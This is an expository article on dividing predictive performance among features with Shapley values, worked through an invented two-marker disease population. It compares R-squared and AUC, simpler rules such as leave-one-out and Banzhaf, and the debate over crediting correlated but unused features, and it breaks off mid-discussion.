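# Dividing predictive performance among features with Shapley values, and why the choice between R-squared, AUC and other measures matters

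## Background: predictive performance and the problem of dividing it

A prediction function uses the *features* of a case, such as a patient's age, a blood test or a genetic marker, to forecast an unknown *outcome*, such as whether the patient will fall ill. A *predictiveness measure* scores how well the function predicts the outcome in a population, with higher scores being better. Two of the most common measures are R-squared and the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Each summarizes the performance of the whole function, with all its features, in a single number.

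People often want to know how much each feature contributes to that score. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, give the example of hospital administrators who must decide which measurements to collect for predicting patient outcomes. Dividing the score among the features can help them decide. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and the same rule can be applied to features. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces its use for dividing R-squared in linear regression to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold in 1980. Williamson and Feng allow any predictiveness measure in place of R-squared. The choice matters because features can receive quite different shares under different measures, even in the same population.

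### An invented disease

A population with two features is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that a disease has two markers. Marker A is rare, and 5% of people carry it. Marker B is common, and 50% carry it. The markers are independent, so carriers of A are no more likely than anyone else to carry B. A person's risk of the disease is

$$0.1 + 0.7A + 0.2B,$$

where A and B equal 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. This gives four groups:

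| Group | Share of population | Risk | Ill, per 10,000 people | Healthy, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither marker | 47.5% | 0.1 | 475 | 4,275 |
| B only | 47.5% | 0.3 | 1,425 | 3,325 |
| A only | 2.5% | 0.8 | 200 | 50 |
| Both markers | 2.5% | 1.0 | 250 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.235 | 2,350 | 7,650 |

The *prevalence*, the proportion of the population with a positive outcome, is therefore 0.235. Marker A raises a carrier's risk far more than B does, but few people carry A.

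Here the whole population is known. In practice a researcher has only a *sample*, a limited number of people from the population, and must infer the rest. A sample of 200 people from this population would contain about ten carriers of A and about five carriers of both markers. Any score from such a sample would depend partly on which people happened to be drawn. An *estimand* is the exact population quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate. It is worth choosing the estimand before thinking about data, because a larger sample brings an estimate closer to the estimand but doesn't show whether that estimand was the right one.

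### Two scores and the best possible prediction

R-squared compares the errors of a prediction function with the errors of the simplest possible forecast, which gives everyone the population average. Write Y for the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), X for the features and f for the prediction function. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E[(Y - f(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between outcome and prediction over the population. The denominator is the variance of the outcome, which is also the mean squared error of predicting the average outcome for everyone. A perfect function scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. A function scores below 0 if its mean squared error is larger than the variance.

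AUC applies to yes-or-no outcomes and looks only at order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\{f(X_1) > f(X_0)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\{f(X_1) = f(X_0)\},$$

where X₁ holds the features of the positive case and X₀ those of the negative one. The curve in the name comes from sliding a cut-off through all possible scores and plotting the share of positive cases above the cut-off against the share of negative cases above it. The area under that curve equals the probability just given. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, found well over 15,000 scientific papers from 2019 alone in a search for the curve's name. They also list the properties that matter most here: a perfect feature has an AUC of 1, a feature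 independent of the outcome has an AUC of one half, and no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes the result.

Both formulas score a particular function f, and a badly chosen f can make good features look useless. To measure how well the features themselves can predict the outcome, *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) uses the *oracle prediction function*, which scores highest on the chosen measure among all functions of the available features. The oracle can still be wrong about who will fall ill, because it predicts only from those features. If a feature is removed, the new oracle is the best function of the remaining features.

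For R-squared, the oracle is the conditional mean, the average outcome among people with the same feature values. When the outcome is yes or no, this is the risk. Williamson and colleagues prove that the risk is also optimal for AUC. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, flagging people in order of risk catches the largest possible share of the ill for any given share of healthy people flagged by mistake, so ranking by risk gives the largest area under the curve. In the invented population, the function that assigns 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 to the four groups is therefore the oracle for both measures.

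Its R-squared takes two steps. In a group with risk r, a proportion r of people fall ill and the forecast misses them by 1 − r, while the others stay healthy and it misses them by r. The mean squared error within the group is therefore r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r², or r(1 − r). Weighting the groups by size gives

0.475 × 0.09 + 0.475 × 0.21 + 0.025 × 0.16 + 0.025 × 0 = 0.1465.

The variance of the outcome is 0.235 × 0.765 = 0.1798, so R-squared is 1 − 0.1465/0.1798 = 0.185. No model can do better with these two markers. R-squared is low because most people are in groups with a risk of 0.1 or 0.3, and within each group who falls ill is a matter of chance.

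AUC is easiest to calculate by counting pairs. Among 10,000 people, 2,350 of whom are ill, there are 2,350 × 7,650 = 17,977,500 ways to pair an ill person with a healthy one.

- The ill person has the higher score in 9,524,375 pairs. These are 1,425 × 4,275 with an ill person from the B-only group, 200 × 7,600 with one from the A-only group, and 250 × 7,650 with one who carries both markers.
- The two people tie in 6,778,750 pairs, because they come from the same group: 475 × 4,275, plus 1,425 × 3,325, plus 200 × 50.
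- The healthy person has the higher score in the remaining 1,674,375.

AUC is (9,524,375 + ½ × 6,778,750) / 17,977,500 = **0.718**.

The rule for ties matters here. Williamson and colleagues define AUC with a strict inequality, which gives ties no credit, rather than counting each tie as one half. The two versions give the same result with continuous scores, because ties hardly ever occur. With two yes-or-no markers, however, more than a third of all pairs tie, and the strict version would be only 0.530. Counting ties as one half also gives a function that uses no features an AUC of 0.5, so AUC, unlike R-squared, does not start from zero.

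R-squared and AUC measure different things even when they have the same oracle. Halving every predicted risk, to 0.05, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.5, keeps the groups in the same order, so AUC stays at 0.718. R-squared falls from 0.185 to 0.062 because the predicted risks are now far too low.

### What a feature adds depends on the others

The obvious way to divide a score is to credit each feature with the improvement it brings, which depends on the features already in the model. One could measure the improvement by adding the feature to a model that has none, or by removing it from the model that has them all.

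Suppose a second laboratory offers a test for marker A that always agrees with the first laboratory's. With both tests and marker B in the data, R-squared is still 0.185. Removing either test leaves R-squared unchanged because the other carries the same information, so judging each test by the effect of removing it would give both no credit. Removing both, however, loses the information about A. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give a simple mathematical version in which the outcome is the sum of two features with equal variance. If the features are independent, each accounts for half of the outcome's variance. If they are perfectly correlated, each predicts the outcome perfectly by itself but adds nothing once the other is known. In that case, crediting features for what they achieve alone would hand out 200% of the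 score, and crediting them for what they add last would hand out none of it.

Some features are predictive only in combination. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, describe an outcome equal to the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise. Each feature is as often negative as positive, so neither one alone helps predict whether the product will be high or low. But whichever feature is added last accounts for all of the predictable variance. Testing each feature alone therefore gives it too little credit and adding it last gives it too much, the reverse of what happens with the duplicate tests. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, object that dropping one feature at a time misses features that duplicate each other, and that testing one feature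 at a time underrates features that work together.

Both comparisons are legitimate. A clinic that can afford only one cheap test needs to know how well that test predicts alone. A clinic considering an addition to a full panel needs to know how much the new test adds after all the others. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore tie the choice of estimand to the decision. In general, though, neither comparison gives shares that add up to the total. Under squared error, the different calculations agree only in special cases, such as independent features with additive effects. The invented population is one of these cases, so its R-squared divides between A and B without dispute, but its AUC does not. The Shapley rule handles the general case by averaging what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be added.

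### Two neighbouring questions

*Population importance* is how much a feature contributes to the performance of the best possible predictor, and *model importance* is how much it contributes to the performance of one fitted model. Suppose a crude decision tree for the invented disease uses only marker A, predicting a risk of 0.9 for carriers and 0.2 for everyone else. Marker B has no importance in this model, although it adds 0.2 to the risk of everyone who carries it. Someone auditing the tree needs to know that it ignores B, but someone deciding whether to test patients for B needs to know how B affects risk. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction under the names model-based and universal predictive power, and note that the two coincide in certain cases where the model is optimal. Williamson and Feng point out that model importance necessarily varies from one fitted model to the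 next, whereas population importance does not depend on the fitting procedure. Population importance still has to be estimated through fitted models, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish two errors that result. Model error is the difference between the population importance and the importance that the fitted models would show if evaluated on the entire population. It occurs when a linear model misses a curved relationship, for example, or when a flexible model has too little training data. Estimation error occurs because the evaluation uses a finite sample and sometimes a numerical approximation, and more evaluation data reduces this error but not model error.

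Dividing performance is also different from explaining a single prediction. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, takes one person's prediction and divides its difference from the average prediction among the features. Suppose someone carries A but not B and has a predicted risk of 0.8, against an average of 0.235. The presence of A contributes +0.665 to the difference of 0.565, and the absence of B contributes −0.1. The calculation doesn't use whether the person fell ill, so it would come out the same for a model whose predictions were badly wrong. Averaging these contributions over people doesn't divide performance either, because each marker's contributions average to exactly zero across the population. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods like SHAP, which attribute the prediction of a fixed model to its inputs, from population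 methods, which decompose predictive risk (the expected error of prediction). However, Covert and colleagues show that applying the SHAP calculation to each person's prediction error instead of the prediction, and then averaging over the population, gives a Shapley division of the model's performance.

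## How the Shapley rule divides a score

In cooperative game theory, a game is a list of what every possible group of players could earn by working together. Shapley's rule uses this list to assign each player a payment. Applying the rule to a predictiveness measure means treating the features as players and the score that a group of features can reach as the group's earnings.

### From subset values to shares

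The calculation starts with the *subset value* v(S), the predictiveness when only the features in the subset S are available. Every subset needs a value, including the empty one, whose value is the *baseline*. Williamson and Feng use the score of the oracle prediction function for each subset and call the resulting share the Shapley population variable importance measure, or SPVIM.

In the invented population, if only marker A is available, the best function assigns a risk of 0.9 to carriers and 0.2 to everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 450 carriers of A are ill and 50 are healthy, while 1,900 non-carriers are ill and 7,600 are healthy. Of the 17,977,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy person, the ill person has the higher score in 450 × 7,600 = 3,420,000 and ties in another 14,462,500, which gives an AUC of 0.5925. The same calculation for marker B gives an AUC of 0.6391.

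| Features available | Subset value (AUC) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5925 |
| B | 0.6391 |
| A and B | 0.7183 |

A feature's *marginal contribution* to a subset is the rise in subset value when the feature joins it. Marker A contributes 0.0925 to the empty subset but only 0.0793 to the subset that already holds B. To settle on one number, imagine adding the features one at a time, note what each contributes on arrival, and average over all possible orders. The result is the feature's *Shapley share*. Two features have two orders:

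| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.0925 | 0.1259 | 0.2183 |
| B, then A | 0.0793 | 0.1391 | 0.2183 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.0859 | 0.1325 | 0.2183 |

These figures come from the exact counts, so the rounded entries may add up to 0.0001 more or less than their totals. Marker B receives about 61% of the improvement and marker A about 39%. Williamson and Feng note that neither share can be negative, because an oracle's predictions need not use an extra feature, so adding one never lowers its score.

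Each marker adds less when it arrives second, even though the markers are independent. This is mainly because AUC depends on how many pairs of one ill and one healthy person are ranked correctly. In 1,068,750 pairs, the ill person has both markers and the healthy person has neither. Either marker alone ranks such a pair correctly, so adding the other can't improve the result.

### The formula and its weights

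Write p for the number of features, N for the full set of them, and φⱼ for the share of feature j. For an order π of the features, let B(π, j) be the set of features that come before j. The average over orders is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B(\pi,j)\cup\{j\}\big) - v\big(B(\pi,j)\big)\Big].$$

Many orders repeat the same marginal contribution, because what j adds depends on which features came before it and not on how they lined up. Suppose the features before j form the subset S. They could have arrived in |S|! different orders, where |S| is the number of features in S, and the features after j could follow in (p − |S| − 1)! orders. Collecting these repeats turns the average over orders into a weighted average over subsets:

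$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big].$$

Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, give an equivalent description of the weights, in which all group sizes are equally likely and so are all groups of the same size. Feature j is equally likely to take any position in a random order, so each size of S has a total weight of 1/p, divided equally among the subsets of that size.

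With two features every weight is ½, so the weights only become visible with three. Suppose the second laboratory's duplicate test for marker A joins the data as feature A′. Six orders are now possible, and the share of A is built up as follows:

| Features before A | Orders | Weight | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A A′ B, A B A′ | 1/3 | 0.0925 |
| A′ | A′ A B | 1/6 | 0 |
| B | B A A′ | 1/6 | 0.0793 |
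| A′ and B | A′ B A, B A′ A | 1/3 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.0440. A′ receives the same amount by the same arithmetic, and B receives 0.1303.

The subset formula has far fewer terms than the sum over orders, but the number still grows quickly. Each feature is either in a subset or out of it, so p features have 2^p subsets. Half of these lack feature j, and the formula compares each of them with the subset that adds j, so even one feature's share depends on all 2^p subset values. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have 1,048,576, compared with more than two billion billion orders. Each subset needs its own best prediction function, so with many features researchers estimate the shares from a random sample of subsets.

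### Four axioms and one rule

The usual argument for averaging over orders, rather than dividing the score some other way, is that only Shapley's rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, states four of them in terms of players and payments. They carry over to features as follows.

*Efficiency* means that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the rise from the baseline to the score with all features. The two markers therefore divide 0.2183, not the whole AUC of 0.7183. Game theorists often write the total as v(N) because they set the value of the empty group to zero. This property is unrelated to statistical efficiency, which concerns the variance of an estimate. Williamson and Feng avoid the clash by calling the property additivity, but that is the usual name of another axiom on the list.

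*Symmetry* means that two features receive equal shares if they contribute equally to every subset that contains neither. This condition holds for any two features that determine each other, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Owen and Prieur (2016) give an extreme example in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. Their output is 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. The two inputs receive equal shares, even though x₁ has by far the larger coefficient and variance, because either one determines the output exactly.

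The *null feature* axiom gives a share of zero to a feature that adds nothing to any subset. The duplicate test A′ isn't null because it adds 0.0925 to the empty subset, even though it adds nothing once A is present.

*Additivity* concerns sums of value functions. If one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its two shares. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with two datasets and a score built from binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a predicted probability moves away from the actual outcome. The shares for the pooled data equal the sum of the shares for the separate datasets. That works because the penalty is a sum over cases. It fails for AUC, since pooling the patients of two hospitals creates new pairs with one patient from each. For AUC, additivity is more useful for combining measures on the same population.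 If a hospital scored predictions by the average of AUC and R-squared, each feature's share would be the average of its AUC share and its R-squared share. (The risk is the oracle for both measures, so it is also the oracle for their average.)

Shapley proved in 1953 that averaging over orders is the only rule that satisfies all these conditions. His own list of conditions was shorter. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives three axioms, one of which combines efficiency and the null feature condition.

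The rule is unique because its conditions fully determine each feature's share. Any set of subset values can be broken into the baseline plus a series of blocks, where the block for a subset T is an amount c that counts only when every feature in T is available. Within a block, the features outside T are null and receive nothing. The features inside T are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts by symmetry, and those amounts add up to c by efficiency. Each therefore receives c divided by the number of features in T. By additivity, each feature's total share is the sum of what it receives from the blocks.

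In the invented population, the blocks for AUC are 0.0925 for A alone, 0.1391 for B alone, and −0.0132 for the pair. The pair's block is negative because the two markers together add less than the sum of what they add separately. Splitting it equally takes 0.0066 from each marker, which again gives 0.0859 for A and 0.1325 for B.

All the axioms are necessary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that other rules become possible as soon as one axiom goes. It is easy to find examples:

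- Always adding the features in alphabetical order and crediting each with what it contributes violates only symmetry.
- Dividing the improvement equally among all features violates only the null feature axiom.
- Dividing it equally among the features that are not null violates only additivity.
- Crediting each feature with its score alone violates only efficiency.

The uniqueness result is therefore only as convincing as its axioms, and additivity is the hardest to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. But uniqueness can be proved without it. As Serrano explains, Peyton Young showed in 1985 that a condition called marginality can replace both additivity and the null feature axiom. For features, marginality means that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two populations has the same share in both, even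 if the other features' contributions differ. The Shapley rule is the only one that satisfies marginality, efficiency and symmetry.

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) doubt that axioms designed for players in a game belong in statistics. They ask why a measure of importance should have to behave well on every subset of the features, when most subsets give poor models that nobody would use. They also see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise argues that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any tangible property.

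This complaint is only partly right. A share has the units of the measure, and marker A's share of 0.0859 is the average rise in AUC when A is added at a random point in the order. But no actual decision produces that rise. When a clinic starts using marker A, AUC rises by 0.0925 if it had no marker before and by 0.0793 if it already had B.

The classical axioms also do not guarantee that the shares will lead to a good choice of features, as Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showed with counterexamples cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The invented disease provides another counterexample if the second laboratory duplicates the test for B instead of the test for A. Each B test then receives 0.0673, and the A test receives 0.0837. A clinic that could afford only one test and picked the one with the largest share would choose A and get an AUC of 0.5925, although either B test would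 have given it 0.6391.

### The shares as an additive approximation

The same shares come out of a quite different calculation. Suppose someone wants to summarize all 2^p subset values by giving each feature a fixed number of points, so that the value of any subset is roughly the baseline plus the points of its members. This is a regression problem in which the subsets are the data and the points are the coefficients. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set it out as follows. Choose φ₁, …, φₚ to minimize

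$$\sum_{0<|S|<p} \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}\Big(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Big)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

The binomial coefficient in the weight is the number of subsets the same size as S. The approximation is exact for the empty set by construction and for the full set because of the constraint. For the subsets in between, the Shapley shares give the closest fit under these weights. Some works write the weight as one divided by the binomial coefficient "p − 2 choose |S| − 1". *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) shows that the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect the solution.

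With two markers, the only subsets between empty and full are the two single-marker subsets, and they have equal weight. Matching both exactly would require 0.0925 points for A and 0.1391 for B, a total of 0.2315. The constraint requires the two values to sum to 0.2183, so the least-squares solution subtracts half the excess from each. A receives 0.0859 and B receives 0.1325, so the approximation is 0.0066 too low for each single-marker subset.

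The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Covert and colleagues concede that the weights may not be intuitive, but defend them as the only ones that lead to the Shapley properties.

The phrase "best additive approximation" can sound like a stronger recommendation than it is, because "best" means best for a particular choice of weights. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule for dividing a game's value solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints. They credit Charnes and colleagues with deriving the Shapley value this way in 1988, and Hammer and Holzman with showing that equal weights and no constraints lead to another rule, the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with the same weight for every subset. The case for Shapley's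 weights therefore rests on the axioms. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) proposes a more radical option, which is to give up the additive form.

### Two simpler rules

Covert and colleagues compare seemingly unrelated methods by treating each as an additive approximation. They call a method an *additive importance measure* if the sum of its scores for the features in a subset, plus a constant, approximates the subset's value. The methods differ mainly in which subsets they approximate well. Their own method, SAGE, applies the Shapley rule to a fitted model's performance and so accounts for all subsets.

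The two simplest measures use only one marginal contribution per feature. *Feature-alone importance* is v({j}) − v(∅), the rise when j joins the empty subset. *Leave-one-out importance* is v(N) − v(N∖{j}), the loss when j drops out of the full set. Statisticians often call it LOCO, for "leave out covariates". For AUC in the invented population, the three additive approximations look like this:

| Features available | Actual value | From feature-alone scores | From leave-one-out scores | From Shapley shares |
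|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5132 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5925 | 0.5925 | 0.5925 | 0.5859 |
| B | 0.6391 | 0.6391 | 0.6391 | 0.6325 |
| A and B | 0.7183 | 0.7315 | 0.7183 | 0.7183 |

Feature-alone scores give the correct AUC for no markers or one marker, but adding them up overstates the AUC of the two markers together by 0.0132. Leave-one-out scores give the correct AUC when at most one marker is missing, but subtracting both scores from the full model's AUC leaves 0.5132 for no markers, instead of 0.5. Shapley shares give the correct AUC for no markers and for both together, but are slightly off for each marker alone.

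Both simple measures, a feature's value alone and the loss when it is left out, are terms in the Shapley formula, each with a weight of 1/p. With two features, these are the only terms, so the Shapley share is their average. With ten features, they make up only a fifth of the weight, and the rest goes to the feature's contributions when it is added to subsets of one to eight other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of leave-one-out scores across all the smaller models that a feature could belong to.

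The simple measures take much less computation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts one subset per feature for each of them and all 2^p subsets for the Shapley value. With twenty features, that is 21 subset values, including the empty or full set, instead of more than a million. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a version of leave-one-out for this reason and because it is easy to interpret as the increase in prediction error when a feature is removed.

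What the cheaper measures miss is clearest when two features are identical. With both tests for marker A in the data, the rules give the following scores for AUC:

| Rule | A | A′ | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 0.0925 | 0.0925 | 0.1391 | 0.3240 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1259 | 0.1259 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.0429 | 0.0429 | 0.1292 | 0.2150 |
| Shapley share | 0.0440 | 0.0440 | 0.1303 | 0.2183 |

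Leave-one-out importance gives each test zero, although dropping both would lower the AUC by 0.0793. Feature-alone importance counts the information about marker A twice. The Shapley rule divides the credit equally between the two tests, as symmetry requires, and the shares of all the features still add up to exactly 0.2183.

However, duplicating a test also changes what the other features receive. A single test for A had a share of 0.0859, whereas two identical tests have a combined share of 0.0881, and the share of B falls from 0.1325 to 0.1303, although nothing about the disease has changed. B's share falls because B makes its larger contribution of 0.1391 when it comes first, and it now comes first in a third of the orders instead of half. With ten tests for A, B would come first in only one order out of eleven. As the number of copies grows, B's share falls towards 0.1259 and the combined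 share of the A tests rises towards 0.0925, while the share of each A test shrinks towards zero. Shapley shares therefore depend on how the information in a dataset is represented as features.

The Banzhaf value avoids this problem for a pair of duplicates. The two tests together receive 0.0859, the same as a single test would. *Explaining by Removing* calls the general property 2-efficiency, which means that merging two features into one gives the merged feature the sum of their values. However, the values no longer add up to the improvement being divided, and here they fall short by 0.0033. *Explaining by Removing* concludes that which property matters more may depend on the use. Someone who only wants to compare features may not mind the shortfall, but it is hard to accept for someone who wants to divide up a score.

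## Dividing R-squared, and the dispute over correlated features

Statisticians were averaging over orders before most of them connected the method with game theory. They wanted to divide the R-squared of a linear regression among its features. A linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. R-squared splits into one part per feature when the features are uncorrelated, and nobody disputes that division. When features are correlated, some of the R-squared belongs to no single feature, and statisticians still disagree about how to divide that part.

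### From regression to Shapley effects

In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping (2007) reviews early attempts to divide R-squared. In 1960, Hoffman proposed multiplying each feature's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. These products add up to R-squared, but some can be negative. Suppose the outcome is exactly x₁ − 0.3x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The outcome's variance is then 0.73, which Hoffman's method splits into 0.82 for x₁ and −0.09 for x₂, even though x₂ improves predictions whether it is used alone or added to x₁. Grömping rejects the method for this reason.

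Lindeman, Merenda and Gold suggested in 1980 that researchers add the features to the model in every possible order and average the extra variance each one explains. In the example, x₂ explains 0.090 if it comes first and 0.058 if it comes second, so its share is 0.074. The remaining 0.656 goes to x₁. Statisticians call the method LMG, after its inventors' initials. Grömping suggests that it stayed outside the mainstream because it took a lot of computing power and its original justification was rather ad hoc.

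Others kept reinventing the idea. Chevan and Sutherland published it in 1991 as "hierarchical partitioning", and a year later Stufken pointed out that they were calculating Shapley values. Budescu's "dominance analysis" of 1993 leads to the same shares. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) started from the Shapley value and offered it as a remedy for multicollinearity, the strong correlation among features that makes regression coefficients unreliable and can give useful features a negative contribution.

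In *Regression games*, Pintér takes the early rediscovery as a sign that the idea is natural, and also closes a gap in the axiomatic argument for it. Proofs that Shapley's rule is unique usually consider every possible game, but a linear regression can't produce every game. For example, if two features are each useless alone, no linear combination of them can predict the outcome either. Some other rule might therefore have satisfied the axioms on the games that regressions do produce. Pintér uses a version of Peyton Young's conditions to show that no other rule does.

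Engineers arrived at the same calculation while studying computer models of physical systems with uncertain inputs. They use *sensitivity analysis* to measure how much of the variance in a model's output comes from each input. In 2014 Art Owen derived the Shapley value of variance explained for independent inputs. Song and colleagues recommended it for dependent inputs in 2016 and named the results *Shapley effects*.

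### Variance explained as the subset value

For Shapley effects, the value of a subset S of the features is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[f(x)\mid x_S]\big).$$

The inner part, E[f(x) | x_S], is the best prediction of the output f(x) from only the features in S. If S is empty, this prediction is a constant, so its variance is zero. If S contains every feature, the prediction is f(x), so v(S) is the whole variance of f.

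When f is the conditional mean of an outcome Y, dividing v(S) by the variance of Y gives the R-squared of the oracle prediction function for S. The R-squared for all the features together is 1 if they fully determine the outcome, as the inputs to a computer model usually do, and lower if the outcome is noisy, as illness is.

A marginal contribution also takes a simple form:

$$v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S) = E\Big[\big(E[f\mid x_{S\cup\{j\}}] - E[f\mid x_S]\big)^2\Big].$$

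The right-hand side is the mean squared change in the best prediction when feature j becomes known. It can't be negative, so neither can an average of such terms. Owen and Prieur count this as a main advantage over an earlier extension of the analysis of variance to dependent inputs. That method could give a negative score to an input that affects the output, and so rank it below an input that has no effect. It also failed when some combinations of input values were impossible, and even for correlated inputs with a normal distribution.

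Song and colleagues found that the shares stay the same if the value of a subset S is instead E[Var(f | x₋S)], the average variance that remains when every feature outside S is known. Using this value amounts to adding the features in reverse order, which doesn't change the shares because the Shapley value averages over all orders.

If the features are independent, the shares have an even simpler form. The variance of f then splits into components σᵤ², one for each group u of features. The component for a single feature is the variance that it explains alone, and the component for a larger group is the variance due to an interaction among all its members. Owen's theorem is

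$$\phi_j = \sum_{u\,\ni\, j} \frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|},$$

so each component is split equally among the features in its group. Take f = x₁ + x₂x₃, with independent features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The group {1} has a component of 1, the group {2, 3} has a component of 1, and all other components are zero. The share of x₁ is therefore 1, and x₂ and x₃ receive ½ each. In the invented population the risk has no interaction, so A receives 0.7² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0233 of its variance and B receives 0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0100.

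These components are the blocks from the proof that the Shapley rule is unique. When the features are independent, every block is a variance and so can't be negative. A feature's Shapley share therefore lies between its feature-alone importance, which leaves out all interactions, and its leave-one-out importance, which counts each of its interactions in full. For x₂ in the example, these two importances are 0 and 1.

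### What correlation changes

Correlated features no longer have this tidy decomposition, but Owen and Prieur give a formula for an important special case. Suppose that f is linear, with coefficients β₁, …, βₚ, and that the features have a joint normal distribution in which no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Then

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j,\ \sum_{k\notin S}\beta_k x_k \,\big|\, x_S\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x_j\mid x_S)}.$$

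The weights are the usual Shapley weights, and the fraction is the additional variance that x_j explains when it is added to S. Once the features in S are known, part of the output is still uncertain because it depends on the features outside S. The numerator depends on how closely x_j varies with this uncertain part, which includes βⱼxⱼ and the terms of all the other features not yet added. A feature therefore gets credit for helping to predict the terms of correlated features until those features are added.

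For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, Grömping's formula for LMG comes to

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1^2 + \beta_1\beta_2\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2\big)\rho^2.$$

The term β₁² is what x₁ would receive without correlation. Correlation changes the variance of the output by 2β₁β₂ρ, and the next term is half of that change. The last term moves credit from the feature with the larger coefficient in absolute value to the one with the smaller.

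That transfer is easiest to see when one of the coefficients is zero. Owen and Prieur consider f = x₁, where x₂ plays no part in the function but has correlation ρ with x₁. Someone who knows only x₂ would predict ρx₂, and this prediction has variance ρ². The two orders are then:

| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − ρ² | ρ² | 1 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 1 − ρ²/2 | ρ²/2 | 1 |

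With a correlation of 0.6, the unused feature receives 0.18 of the variance. With a correlation of 1 or −1, each feature receives half. Grömping's formula gives the same result if β₁ is 0 and β₂ is 1. Grömping had already noted in 2007 that a feature with a zero coefficient can receive a positive share.

The bounds for independent features also fail here. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that, when features are correlated, the two simple measures no longer bound the shares in the same way. In the example, x₂ explains ρ² on its own and adds nothing when it comes last, so the former lower bound is now the upper one.

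Correlation between features can also make a feature useful even if it explains nothing on its own. Pintér gives an example with three features, in which feature 1 is uncorrelated with the outcome. Adding it to feature 2 still raises R-squared from 1/4 to 1/3, because it accounts for some of the variation in feature 2 that is unrelated to the outcome. Its Shapley share is 1/45, and the total R-squared for all three features is 2/5.

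### Should an unused feature receive anything?

Suppose x₁ is the concentration of a toxin in a patient's blood, which determines how ill the patient becomes, and x₂ is the concentration in the urine. In a model that includes the blood test, the urine test has no effect on the predictions. Many statisticians find it odd that the urine test still receives a Shapley value of 0.18.

Grömping lists four criteria for dividing R-squared. The shares should add up to the total, no share should be negative, a feature with a nonzero coefficient should receive something, and a feature with a zero coefficient should receive nothing, which is called *exclusion*. LMG satisfies the first three but violates exclusion whenever an unused feature is correlated with a used one. Barry Feldman argued in 2005 that a division must meet all four, because he regarded a feature with a zero coefficient as spurious.

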